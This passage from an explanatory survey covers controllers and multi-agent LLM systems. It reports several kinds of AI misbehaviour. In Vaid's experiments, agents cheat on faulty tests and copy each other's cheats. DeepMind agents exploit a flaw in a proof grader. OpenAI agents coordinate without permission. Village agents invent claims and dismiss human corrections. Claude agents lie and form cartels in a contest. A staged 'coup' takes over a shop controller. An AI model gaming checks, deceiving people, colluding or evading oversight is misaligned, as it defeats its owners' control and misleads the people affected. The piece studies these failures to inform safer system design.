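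Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, but OpenAI's models did not show a clear one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups. GPT-5-mini was much more effective alone because its groups had trouble with basics such as formatting emails. Anthropic's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models, so Shen and colleagues wrote a second rubric based on OpenAI's published specification. That rubric also showed differences in only some tasks.

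The results show that a model that behaves well alone can behave worse in a group. All five models were old by the end of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how large the difference is in current models.

The consulting results also depend on a language model as judge, which might reward cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics or law, to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the single agents 0.72 and the groups 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the judge's 0.85 and 0.42. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately, at 0.57, so the judge is more useful for comparing averages than for deciding whether a particular proposal is acceptable.

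### A test that only a cheat can pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined the pressure that an automatic check puts on a team of agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem, while a cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer when it recognised the test's input.

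Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the predictions and the analysis before collecting the data. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the figures in this table come from that model.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record of past work | 33% |
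| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |

The teams had no central controller. Each agent could open a shared file with its teammates' code from the previous round, and software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

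Vaid found that one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than working in a team, caused the rise from 7% to 33%. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents who got this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who did not get it and had an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. A controller could have the same effect on its workers just by explaining how it will judge them.

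Among agents whose teammates had all been honest, only 4% cheated, compared with 94% in the table. That comparison overstates the cheat's influence, because cheats appear first on problems where cheating is easy or tempting. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

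Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat in view. This may reflect its training, but one test is not enough to rank companies. Vaid notes that another team found the reverse with slightly older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Permission or a method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that the system tolerates cheating and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% did. Permission therefore matters, but so does knowing the method, since most agents copied the cheat even when they saw that its author had been penalised.

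Honest failures can also make agents more likely to cheat. When the record contained honest code from six teammates that had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with 0% when the record was empty, even though none of the agents had seen an example of cheating.

A controller might try to solve the problem by reading the work itself and rejecting cheats. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 (34%) of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated too. That rate is far above the 7% for agents working alone, but about the same as in the first round of the team experiment, where nobody had seen a cheat, so it is hard to say how many workers the rejected cheat influenced.

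Even this reviewer is more likely than not to approve at least one cheat in about 120 attempts, if it approves 1 in 172 and its mistakes are independent. The figure of 120 is rough because the estimated error rate depends on a single approval. If accepted work goes into a file that all the workers read, one mistake could influence all of them.

A central controller could limit the spread of cheats better than a shared file, because it decides what each worker sees. It could keep rejected work out of its instructions, although Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread. It could also make the spread worse, for instance by sending accepted work to every worker as an example to follow. Because the controller reads every submission, it may also become more willing to accept cheats after accepting one, if accepted cheats influence controllers as they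 influence workers. These experiments did not include a controller, so they did not test this.

A controller could also replace its workers between jobs. In the table's last two rows, the agents faced the second problem in the same conversation as the first. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes: the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

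Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted. A controller should therefore ask agents about faults in the check before it accepts anything.

### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. No work had an "accepted" label.

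In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. The cheating stopped when the problem changed, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

Size alone did not cause the cheating. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. A central controller would remove the links between neighbours, but every worker would be one step away from the controller, so a cheat that it passed on would reach the whole team in one round.

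All these rates come from programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The rates show how agents react when a check contradicts the goal, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. It might happen at a refund desk if the payment software required a photo for every claim, even when the parcel never arrived. A worker could then get the customer's refund through only by cheating, for example by attaching a stock photo.

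### Training the controller on a score

These experiments changed only the models' surroundings. A developer can also change the controller itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

The clearest public example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can direct up to 100 workers. The company's technical report, Kimi Team (2026), *Kimi K2.5*, gives the reward for training it as a controller:

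reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term measures whether the system completed the task and how well. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are meant to help the controller learn to use workers.

When trained on the performance term alone, the controller tends to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. A controller that has not yet learned to delegate will do so badly and score poorly, so it stops delegating before it can improve.

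The parallel term prevents this by rewarding the controller for starting workers. But the controller can then collect the reward by starting dozens of workers that contribute nothing. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and describes it as reward hacking.

The finish term rewards the controller when workers complete their assignments, which discourages it from handing out fragments that no worker can finish. However, the term also rewards very easy assignments. A controller that asks fifty workers to confirm that 4417 is a number would score well on both extra terms.

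Only the performance term gives the controller a reason not to do this, and whether that is enough depends on the weights. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2, pointless workers raise the parallel term from 0 to 1, and a successful task earns a reward of 1. The controller then gains from using pointless workers as long as they lower its chance of success by less than 20 percentage points. If λ₁ is 0.02, the threshold falls to 2 percentage points.

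The Kimi Team therefore reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so that only performance counts by the end. The company has not published the schedule, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies as an open problem. The controller may go back to working alone if the weights fall too early, but it has more time to learn to start pointless workers if they fall too late. That habit could survive because, once the weights are zero, a pointless worker that does not affect the result brings neither reward nor penalty.

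### Counting the longest path

The Kimi Team's other defence is to limit critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when workers run side by side. For a job with T stages,

critical steps = Σ (controller's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest worker in stage t)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. Suppose a job needs 60 steps of work, and the controller spends one step handing it out.

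| Plan | Workers | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does everything | 1 | 61 | 61 |
| Three workers do 20 steps each | 3 | 61 | 21 |
| One does everything, nine do one pointless step each | 10 | 70 | 61 |
| Ten workers each do the whole job | 10 | 601 | 61 |

Measured in critical steps, the last two plans are no faster than a single worker, even though their number of workers makes them look the most parallel. If the limit is 40 critical steps, only the plan with three useful workers finishes in time.

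But this measure also omits the total amount of computing. The last plan uses nearly ten times as much as the first, yet has the same number of critical steps. A controller scored only on critical steps isn't penalized for using extra workers, as long as none of them is slower than the slowest useful one. An owner who pays for every step would need to count total steps too.

The published results suggest that the training worked. Accuracy and the number of workers running in parallel both rose during training. On WideSearch, a test of collecting information from many sources, K2.5 scored 72.7% alone and 79.0% with workers, which also made it up to 4.5 times as fast. Zhang points out that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The results also don't show how much each term contributed.

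K2.5 may use more workers than it needs. When Gao and colleagues compared controllers, K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The reward may have caused this, but the comparison cannot show it because the models differ in many other ways.

When the two extra weights are reduced to zero, the performance term remains, and it is also a proxy. For tasks with checkable answers, the Kimi Team scores the result by fixed rules. For open-ended work, it uses language models as graders, with several rubrics to make them harder to exploit. A controller trained this way can still learn whatever the rules and graders mistakenly reward. If a rule were faulty, like the tests in Vaid's experiments, training would reinforce the cheats that passed it.

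Moonshot kept the method for the next version, Kimi K2.6, which can direct up to 300 workers according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. Moonshot AI's July 2026 announcement of K2.6's successor, *Kimi K3*, does not describe how the company trained K3 as a controller, but it lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. Moonshot says K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous, because its training emphasised long and difficult tasks. The company recommends stricter instructions.

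### Which decision earned the score?

A controller may make hundreds of decisions during a job and receive one score at the end. For each problem, the Kimi Team has the model make several attempts and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and five of eight attempts succeed, so the average is 0.625. Every decision in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, including bad ones that happened to do no harm, while every decision in a failed attempt gets −0.625, including the good ones.

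Good decisions should appear more often in successful attempts, but it can take many attempts for this to show. If hiring a fact-checker raises the chance of success from 65% to 70%, an experimenter would need about 1,400 jobs with the fact-checker and 1,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training a controller poses the same problem for all its decisions at once.

Zhang argues that crediting the decision to start a worker is fundamentally harder than crediting the worker. If a single job succeeds with a fact-checker, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without one, because it was never run that way. A developer can still estimate the average effect of starting a fact-checker across many jobs, as long as the controller starts one in some jobs and not in others. Once the controller stops delegating, this comparison is no longer possible, which is another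 reason for the parallel term.

If the workers learn at the same time as the controller, a better score might come from better assignments or from better workers. The Kimi Team avoids this ambiguity by training only the controller, but the controller then learns to manage those particular workers, and what it has learned may not suit their replacements.

Some researchers try to measure each contribution directly. Zhang describes a method, C3, that replaces one message with alternatives and estimates how the result would have changed. Another method, SHARP, uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds across all possible combinations of the others. A team of ten has 1,024 combinations, so SHARP examines only a sample. SHARP assumes a fixed team, but a controller like K2.5 decides during the job how many workers to use.

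Better measures of credit could create new incentives to cheat. Anderson warns that agents rewarded for their apparent contribution may claim credit for others' work, or hide their own work so that others can't claim it. At the refund desk, a worker rewarded this way might withhold a useful fact about a customer until it could present the answer alone.

### Learning when to stop

Zhang divides a controller's job into five decisions: when to start a worker, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Zhang surveyed 84 works published up to 4 May 2026 and found none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The systems stopped either when an outside check signalled success or after a fixed number of steps.

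Zhang found no method that explicitly weighs the value of another step against its cost. Ordinary training will still affect when a controller stops if the controller can end a job itself and stopping too early lowers its score.

Suppose the refund desk is 90% sure that a $40 claim is genuine, and a second photo would raise its chance of deciding correctly to 93%. If a wrong decision costs $40, the photo is worth 0.03 × $40 = $1.20. The controller should ask for the photo if asking costs 50 cents, and decide at once if asking costs $2. But a controller trained on customers' ratings would learn to stop early and pay, because customers dislike being asked for more photos.

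Limits on length can also teach a model to stop at the wrong time. The Kimi Team found that models trained under a strict output limit often kept their reasoning short even when they were later allowed more output. It addressed this by alternating between training with the limit and training without it. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut the output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance. The method applies to a single model's reasoning, but a controller trained with a fixed number of steps could also learn to stop early even when later allowed more steps.

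### Training workers to take orders

Developers also train models to be workers, which can change what happens when an instruction is wrong. Anderson reports that after an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, the company concluded that training agents to work under a controller was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If this is right, the agents learned a broader habit of deference than OpenAI intended, because they also deferred to agents with no authority over them.

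This is a company's explanation of one incident, not an experiment. A test would compare two copies of a model, only one of them trained as a worker. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training but has no confirmation.

Training agents to resist one another has its own side effects. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by AI agents, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. That result is better evidence of a cause than an explanation after the fact, but it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible,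 because both were left out.

OpenAI plans a narrower remedy. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. At the refund desk, a worker with this training should ignore another worker who tells it to approve every claim. But the training would not help a worker question a controller that has begun to approve every claim, because the controller's instructions arrive through the approved channel.

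## Records of systems in use

A record of a system in use can show how a failure happened, but it rarely shows how often such failures happen, because people mostly write up runs that went badly or unusually well. It also cannot show what another controller would have done with the same job. If the refund desk's log contains forty payments to customers who threatened bad reviews, the owner knows that the controller gives in to threats, but not whether a human manager would have made the same payments.

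### Counting failures in traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, turned such records into counts. They collected traces, which are full logs of what the agents wrote and did in one run, from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Six experts read 150 traces and drew up a list of 14 failure types. To find out whether people could apply the list consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and compared the results using

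κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators reached a κ of 0.88, which would mean they agreed 94% of the time if chance alone produced 50% agreement. OpenAI's o1, a language model, then labelled 1,642 traces. Its agreement with human labels was a κ of 0.77. The shares in this table come from o1's labels.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
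| Design and specification | about 44% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying one's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation's history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination | about 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | about 24% | Stopping too early; checking partly or not at all; checking wrongly |

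The 44% includes agents that ignored clear requirements, so it is not the share of failures that came from a badly chosen goal. Ignoring a clear requirement is almost the opposite of Goodhart's law. The law is easier to recognise in the last group. In one example, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but did not follow the rules of chess.

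The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, in which the three groups' shares were 42%, 37% and 21%. If o1 tends to mislabel one type as another, labelling more traces will not correct that error.

The systems ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably repeat themselves and lose track of a conversation less often. But Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by changing the workflow, so some of the failures came from the design of the systems.

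Newer studies mostly add kinds of failure rather than update the share of failures that each kind accounts for. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when agents deliberate over several rounds, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the same lapses may be common in runs that ended well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fits three cases from a forecasting experiment into the older scheme. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, each agent in a chain trusted the evidence of the one before, and the last gave a confident probability based on very little evidence. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from production systems, including runaway loops and endless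 retries, which are failures to stop. Zhang found that nobody had explicitly trained the decision to stop.

### A manager for a shopkeeper

Anthropic's shop provides a longer record of one language model managing another. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put another agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius (*Project Vend*, Anthropic, 2025).

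Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no transactions at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to Seymour. In one message, Seymour set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, banned prices with a margin below 50%, and required its own approval for every financial decision. It also put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80.

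Besides cutting discounts and tripling refunds, Seymour halved the number of free items and doubled store credits. Refunds and credits cost the shop more per sale than a discount would have. If an item costs the shop $5 and sells for $10, a 20% discount leaves a profit of $3, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses the shop $5. Yet the refund satisfies the rule about margins as Seymour wrote it, because the listed price is still $10.

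The record isn't enough to tell whether the targets caused this or Seymour just tended to approve requests, as it did with roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and notes that Seymour and Claudius were the same underlying model. They also missed the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, both responded enthusiastically until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

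The shop did begin to make money. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive, Seymour, and gives more credit to procedures. Anthropic told Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which made the quotes higher and the waits longer, but more realistic. Claudius also got newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had customers who were tiring of the game. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say what the shop would have earned without Seymour. Running the same shop with a fixed rule for discounts, or with a human manager, would have been a useful comparison.

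Seymour's authority was also easy to take away. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a large block of colleagues had voted for one option, and Claudius announced that a human colleague was the new chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to restore Seymour. The company later lent the set-up to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to the reporter's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5. The reporters then staged a "boardroom coup" against Seymour, who accepted it, and the goods were free again. Anyone who could convince the controller gained control of the whole shop, a weakness Manheim calls goal co-option.

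Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Fortune (2026) describes a café and a shop where a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by telephone and made offers. The shop's agent hired two people, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay whatever the agent decides. These businesses show that a language model can direct a wider range of work than Seymour did, but it may still approve things it should refuse.

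### Months without a manager

In the AI Village, a public experiment by the research group AI Digest, agents from several companies share a goal and a group chat, and no agent is in charge. Each has its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December of that year. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a park, and sold $200 of merchandise.

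Agents spread one another's mistakes. While planning an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. But sharing information helped in a contest to win at video games, where agents copied those who had found easier games and scored higher than they would have alone.

A single agent given a Village goal typically did about as well as the whole group. The organisers ran only a few such trials and describe the Village as a source of "existence proofs", but the results are some evidence that ten extra agents can cost a lot and add little when nobody divides the work.

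In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer, up to a point in 2026 when 27 agents ran for eight hours a day. Many of their goals had no score, so the agents made up their own signs of progress. When asked how they might use a tool for hiring humans, they took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide network of buried time capsules with a dashboard and an email fallback. During a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they put more work into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even when a system's owner has set no measure, because the agents may choose one.

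The worst case came from a project to reduce poverty. The agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, probably with an automatic reply. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof", and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer used the site to check over 100 million possible beneficiaries. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in this and another campaign. Most contained invented claims, but only dozens reached anyone.

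Intentional deception doesn't seem to explain most of this. The organisers went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. Kozobarich suggests memory as the cause instead. An agent in the Village has to condense its notes after every 40 actions, and it tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. If each round of condensing had a 90% chance of keeping a particular doubt, the doubt would have a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. A controller that runs a long job and keeps its own summary would have the same problem, and its workers would see only the conclusion.

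People could not always correct the group. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when humans told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. They took their logs as evidence that the document existed, although the logs showed only that they had searched for it. With a controller, a person would have only one agent to convince. The organisers could also remove an agent, which worked when they removed o3 after it had spread false information for months.

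Newer models did better. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not abandoned its goals or invented resources. Kozobarich expects better models to make fewer individual errors, but doubts that this will fix the tendency to treat agreement as evidence.

### Can each agent be aligned and the group not?

A group of agents without a manager can also acquire one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026 an agent nobody had appointed began assigning work to many other OpenAI agents to get a passing score.

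In *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, the economist Luis Garicano (2026) argues from this case that an owner can give every agent the right incentives and still lose control of the group, because the agents can trade favours that the owner doesn't see. A study of telephone wiremen published in 1939 found such an arrangement. The company paid the men by output, but they had agreed among themselves on a fair day's work and punished anyone who worked much faster or slower.

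The refund desk can show how a trade defeats good incentives. Suppose one worker earns 5 points for every case it closes, and a second worker, who checks the payments, loses 2 points for every bad one it approves. The checker has no reason to approve a bad payment. But if the first worker takes over some of the checker's other tasks, at a cost of 3 points to itself and a gain of 3 to the checker, then

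first worker: 5 − 3 = +2
checker: 3 − 2 = +1

Both now gain from cheating. A deal is possible whenever the members' combined gains from breaking the rule exceed their combined losses. The owner can prevent this deal by raising the checker's penalty above 5 points, or above 50 points if the owner audits only one payment in ten. Economists call such a design collusion-proof. Garicano says that owners should look for any deal that would benefit a group of agents, and that agents that can try thousands of paths in seconds will almost certainly find one if it exists.

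The argument depends on what "aligned" means. In the example, each worker wants points, and the owner has arranged them so that a worker acting alone scores best by being honest. If both workers wanted only what the owner wants, any deal that suited them would also suit the owner. Garicano's conclusion applies to agents that pursue their own scores, which reinforcement learning tends to produce. Agents with better motives can still fail as a group in other ways, as in the study by Shen and colleagues, where agents lost ethical constraints while dividing up the work.

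Vaid's experiments test part of the argument by comparing the same models alone and in groups. The jump in cheating after an accepted cheat confirms that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do. But the agents did not need a deal to cheat. In one experiment, Vaid had the cheater recommend its method to the others in the team chat, and 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent lowered the number to 18. In another experiment, agents working alone cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no author's name on it, and naming a teammate as the author made no difference. These agents copied a method that worked, so removing every profitable trade would not have stopped them.

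Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, whatever its teammates had done. On that problem, training the individual agent was enough, which is evidence against the strongest reading of Garicano. Anderson adds that agents who discover an unauthorised group may already have been looking for a way to cheat. If so, some of what looks like the group's bad influence would come from agents that were already inclined to behave badly.

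In a Google DeepMind case study, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, agents cheated although nobody had planted the first cheat. The researchers only wanted to see how a large group collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to prove, with a message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. They appointed no manager and forbade cheating. The agents correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems counted as solved too. The score reached 100%, although the agents had correctly solved only 52% of the problems.

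Nine of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and five joined them after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, and the other 62 never noticed. Rivalry is a better explanation than collusion for why the five joined. A solved problem disappeared from the list, so honest agents kept losing their work to cheats who needed a fraction of the effort. The 24 objectors reported the flaw and proposed repairs, and one went on strike, but nobody was reading their complaints and they could not remove a false proof from the library.

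The 86 agents that didn't cheat failed to protect the group from the 14 that did. This supports Garicano's practical advice that the owner has to design the organisation as well as the agents, although the mechanism differed from the one in the theory. A controller with the power to reject proofs could have acted on the objectors' reports. It might also have noticed that the group was finishing the leftover problems, which included unsolved conjectures, at about twice its earlier pace. But if the controller's own success had depended on the number of solved problems, it would have had a reason not to investigate.

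A controller also limits deals between workers when they can communicate only with it, but a worker can still win over the controller itself. Seymour, the controller, approved about eight out of nine of Claudius's requests, although Claudius had nothing to offer in return.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

Five days after the DeepMind study, which tbreak dates to 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced a far better result from another very large group of agents. The agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that smooth fluid motion, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this could happen.

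According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff chose the problems and gave different versions of each to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they don't. About 100 agents then unexpectedly solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. In response, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the new proof. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours.

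People therefore chose which problem to attack and where to put the agents, and a language model helped carry ideas between groups. Agents within a group communicated with one another, and OpenAI mentions no controller there. Quanta Magazine likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The result is modest evidence about language-model controllers, but it shows that a very large group of agents can be productive when people set its direction and can tell whether it has succeeded.

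Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture gave more of the coordination to software. The conjecture predicts statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. In December 2026, the company proved one case of the prediction, that the average size of a part of these groups called the 5-torsion is exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports the company's account, in which a system called Cogentic coordinated the agents and produced the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The article does not specify whether a language model or ordinary code did the coordinating. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) adds that Pagano was the only human collaborator, and that Cogentic also translated the main theorems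 of the two papers, which total 261 pages, into a form a computer could check.

Google (2026) reports further successes from a framework for teams of agents, which solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture. None of these accounts compares the team with a single agent. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a complex design with a simple one and counts failures as well as successes. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and having a computer check it solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest, so part of the success is due to the checking.

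The checker in these projects was Lean, a programming language in which a small, fixed program verifies each step of a proof. This check is an unusually good proxy for a controller to use, because the error ξ in M = G + ξ is zero if the theorem is correctly stated and the checker has no flaws. Searching through thousands of attempts then does no harm. People could know that the final proof was valid without predicting what 10,000 agents would do or reading their 2.7 million messages.

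The flaw in DeepMind's earlier experiment was in a lightweight checker, and the difference matters most for hard problems. Let g be the chance that an attempt is a real proof and f the chance that it gets past the checker by exploiting a flaw. Then

share of accepted proofs that are false = f / (f + g)

If f is one in a million and agents solve an easy problem in one attempt out of ten, about one in 100,000 accepted proofs is false. If only one attempt in ten million produces a real proof, 91% of accepted proofs are false. A checker that worked well on easy problems can therefore fail on the hard problems that people most want solved. In DeepMind's experiment, 37 genuine proofs came first and 34 false ones followed, which fits this pattern.

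Even a perfect checker only establishes that the proof matches the formal statement. Somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem. This takes much less time than reading the proof, so the remaining gap between proxy and goal is small enough for a person to inspect. The official wording of a problem can also be a proxy for what people want to know. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow. It doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

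When a language model judges proofs, agents can satisfy it with an argument that is persuasive but wrong. PixelMind AI's *Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician Cracks a 60-Year-Old Group Theory Problem* covers a DeepMind system in which a hierarchy of agents solved an open problem in group theory. The team warned of a "reviewer-pleasing bias" in the system, which had nearly let a flawed proof through. A formal proof checker such as Lean can catch such flaws, but most work that companies give to agents has no equivalent check.

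## Tests of fixed limits placed around the controller

A refund desk has no proof checker, but its owner can still take some decisions away from the language model. Designs for doing this differ in which decisions they leave to the model.

### Code that calls a model for single steps

In the strictest design, the model does not choose the next step. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLM-as-Code* that an ordinary program should run the whole workflow and call a language model only when a step needs judgement. At the refund desk, the program would look up the order, ask the model whether the photo shows a cracked kettle, and then pay or refuse the refund. The model could still misjudge the photo, but the program would not pay until the model had checked it.

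Qi and colleagues argue that repeating, branching and stopping have to happen exactly as specified. Programming languages already guarantee this, whereas a controller that samples its next step can only make it likely. Their example is summarising eight web pages. A three-line loop visits each page once, but a model may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If a controller chooses each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 steps of a long job right 61% of the time. A better model that is right 99.9% of the time per step raises this to 95%, which makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

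These figures are too pessimistic about mistakes a controller can notice and repair, such as fetching a page twice. They are more convincing for irreversible mistakes, such as paying a fraudster before checking the order.

Qi and colleagues tested their design on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the judgements, their agent completed 86.8% of the tasks within 15 steps. When the same model chose its own steps, it completed 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps. The gap was widest on tasks that involved several applications, where the completion rates were 80.0% and 60.2%.

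The 72.1% figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the comparison covers only three of the benchmark's domains. The two agents probably also differed in their tools and instructions, and their "steps" may have been counted differently. The result shows that a code-driven agent can do very well on structured tasks, but not how much of the gain came from moving control into code.

The usual objection to a fixed workflow is that it fails on cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a customer opens the parcel and finds somebody else's medicine. A program that checks for cracked kettles has no branch for this and can at best pass the case to a person. Qi and colleagues concede that a model may be the better controller for open-ended research or brainstorming. They also suggest a compromise in which the program lets the model choose the next stage or explore for a limited number of steps. The model's choices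 are then unpredictable again, but the program still limits both the options and the steps.

Letting a model write new versions of the program's functions also weakens the guarantee. The program adopts a new version once it passes a set of tests. If a test is faulty, as in Vaid's experiments, a function that cheats on it can become permanent code that runs every time.

### Rules on a refund desk

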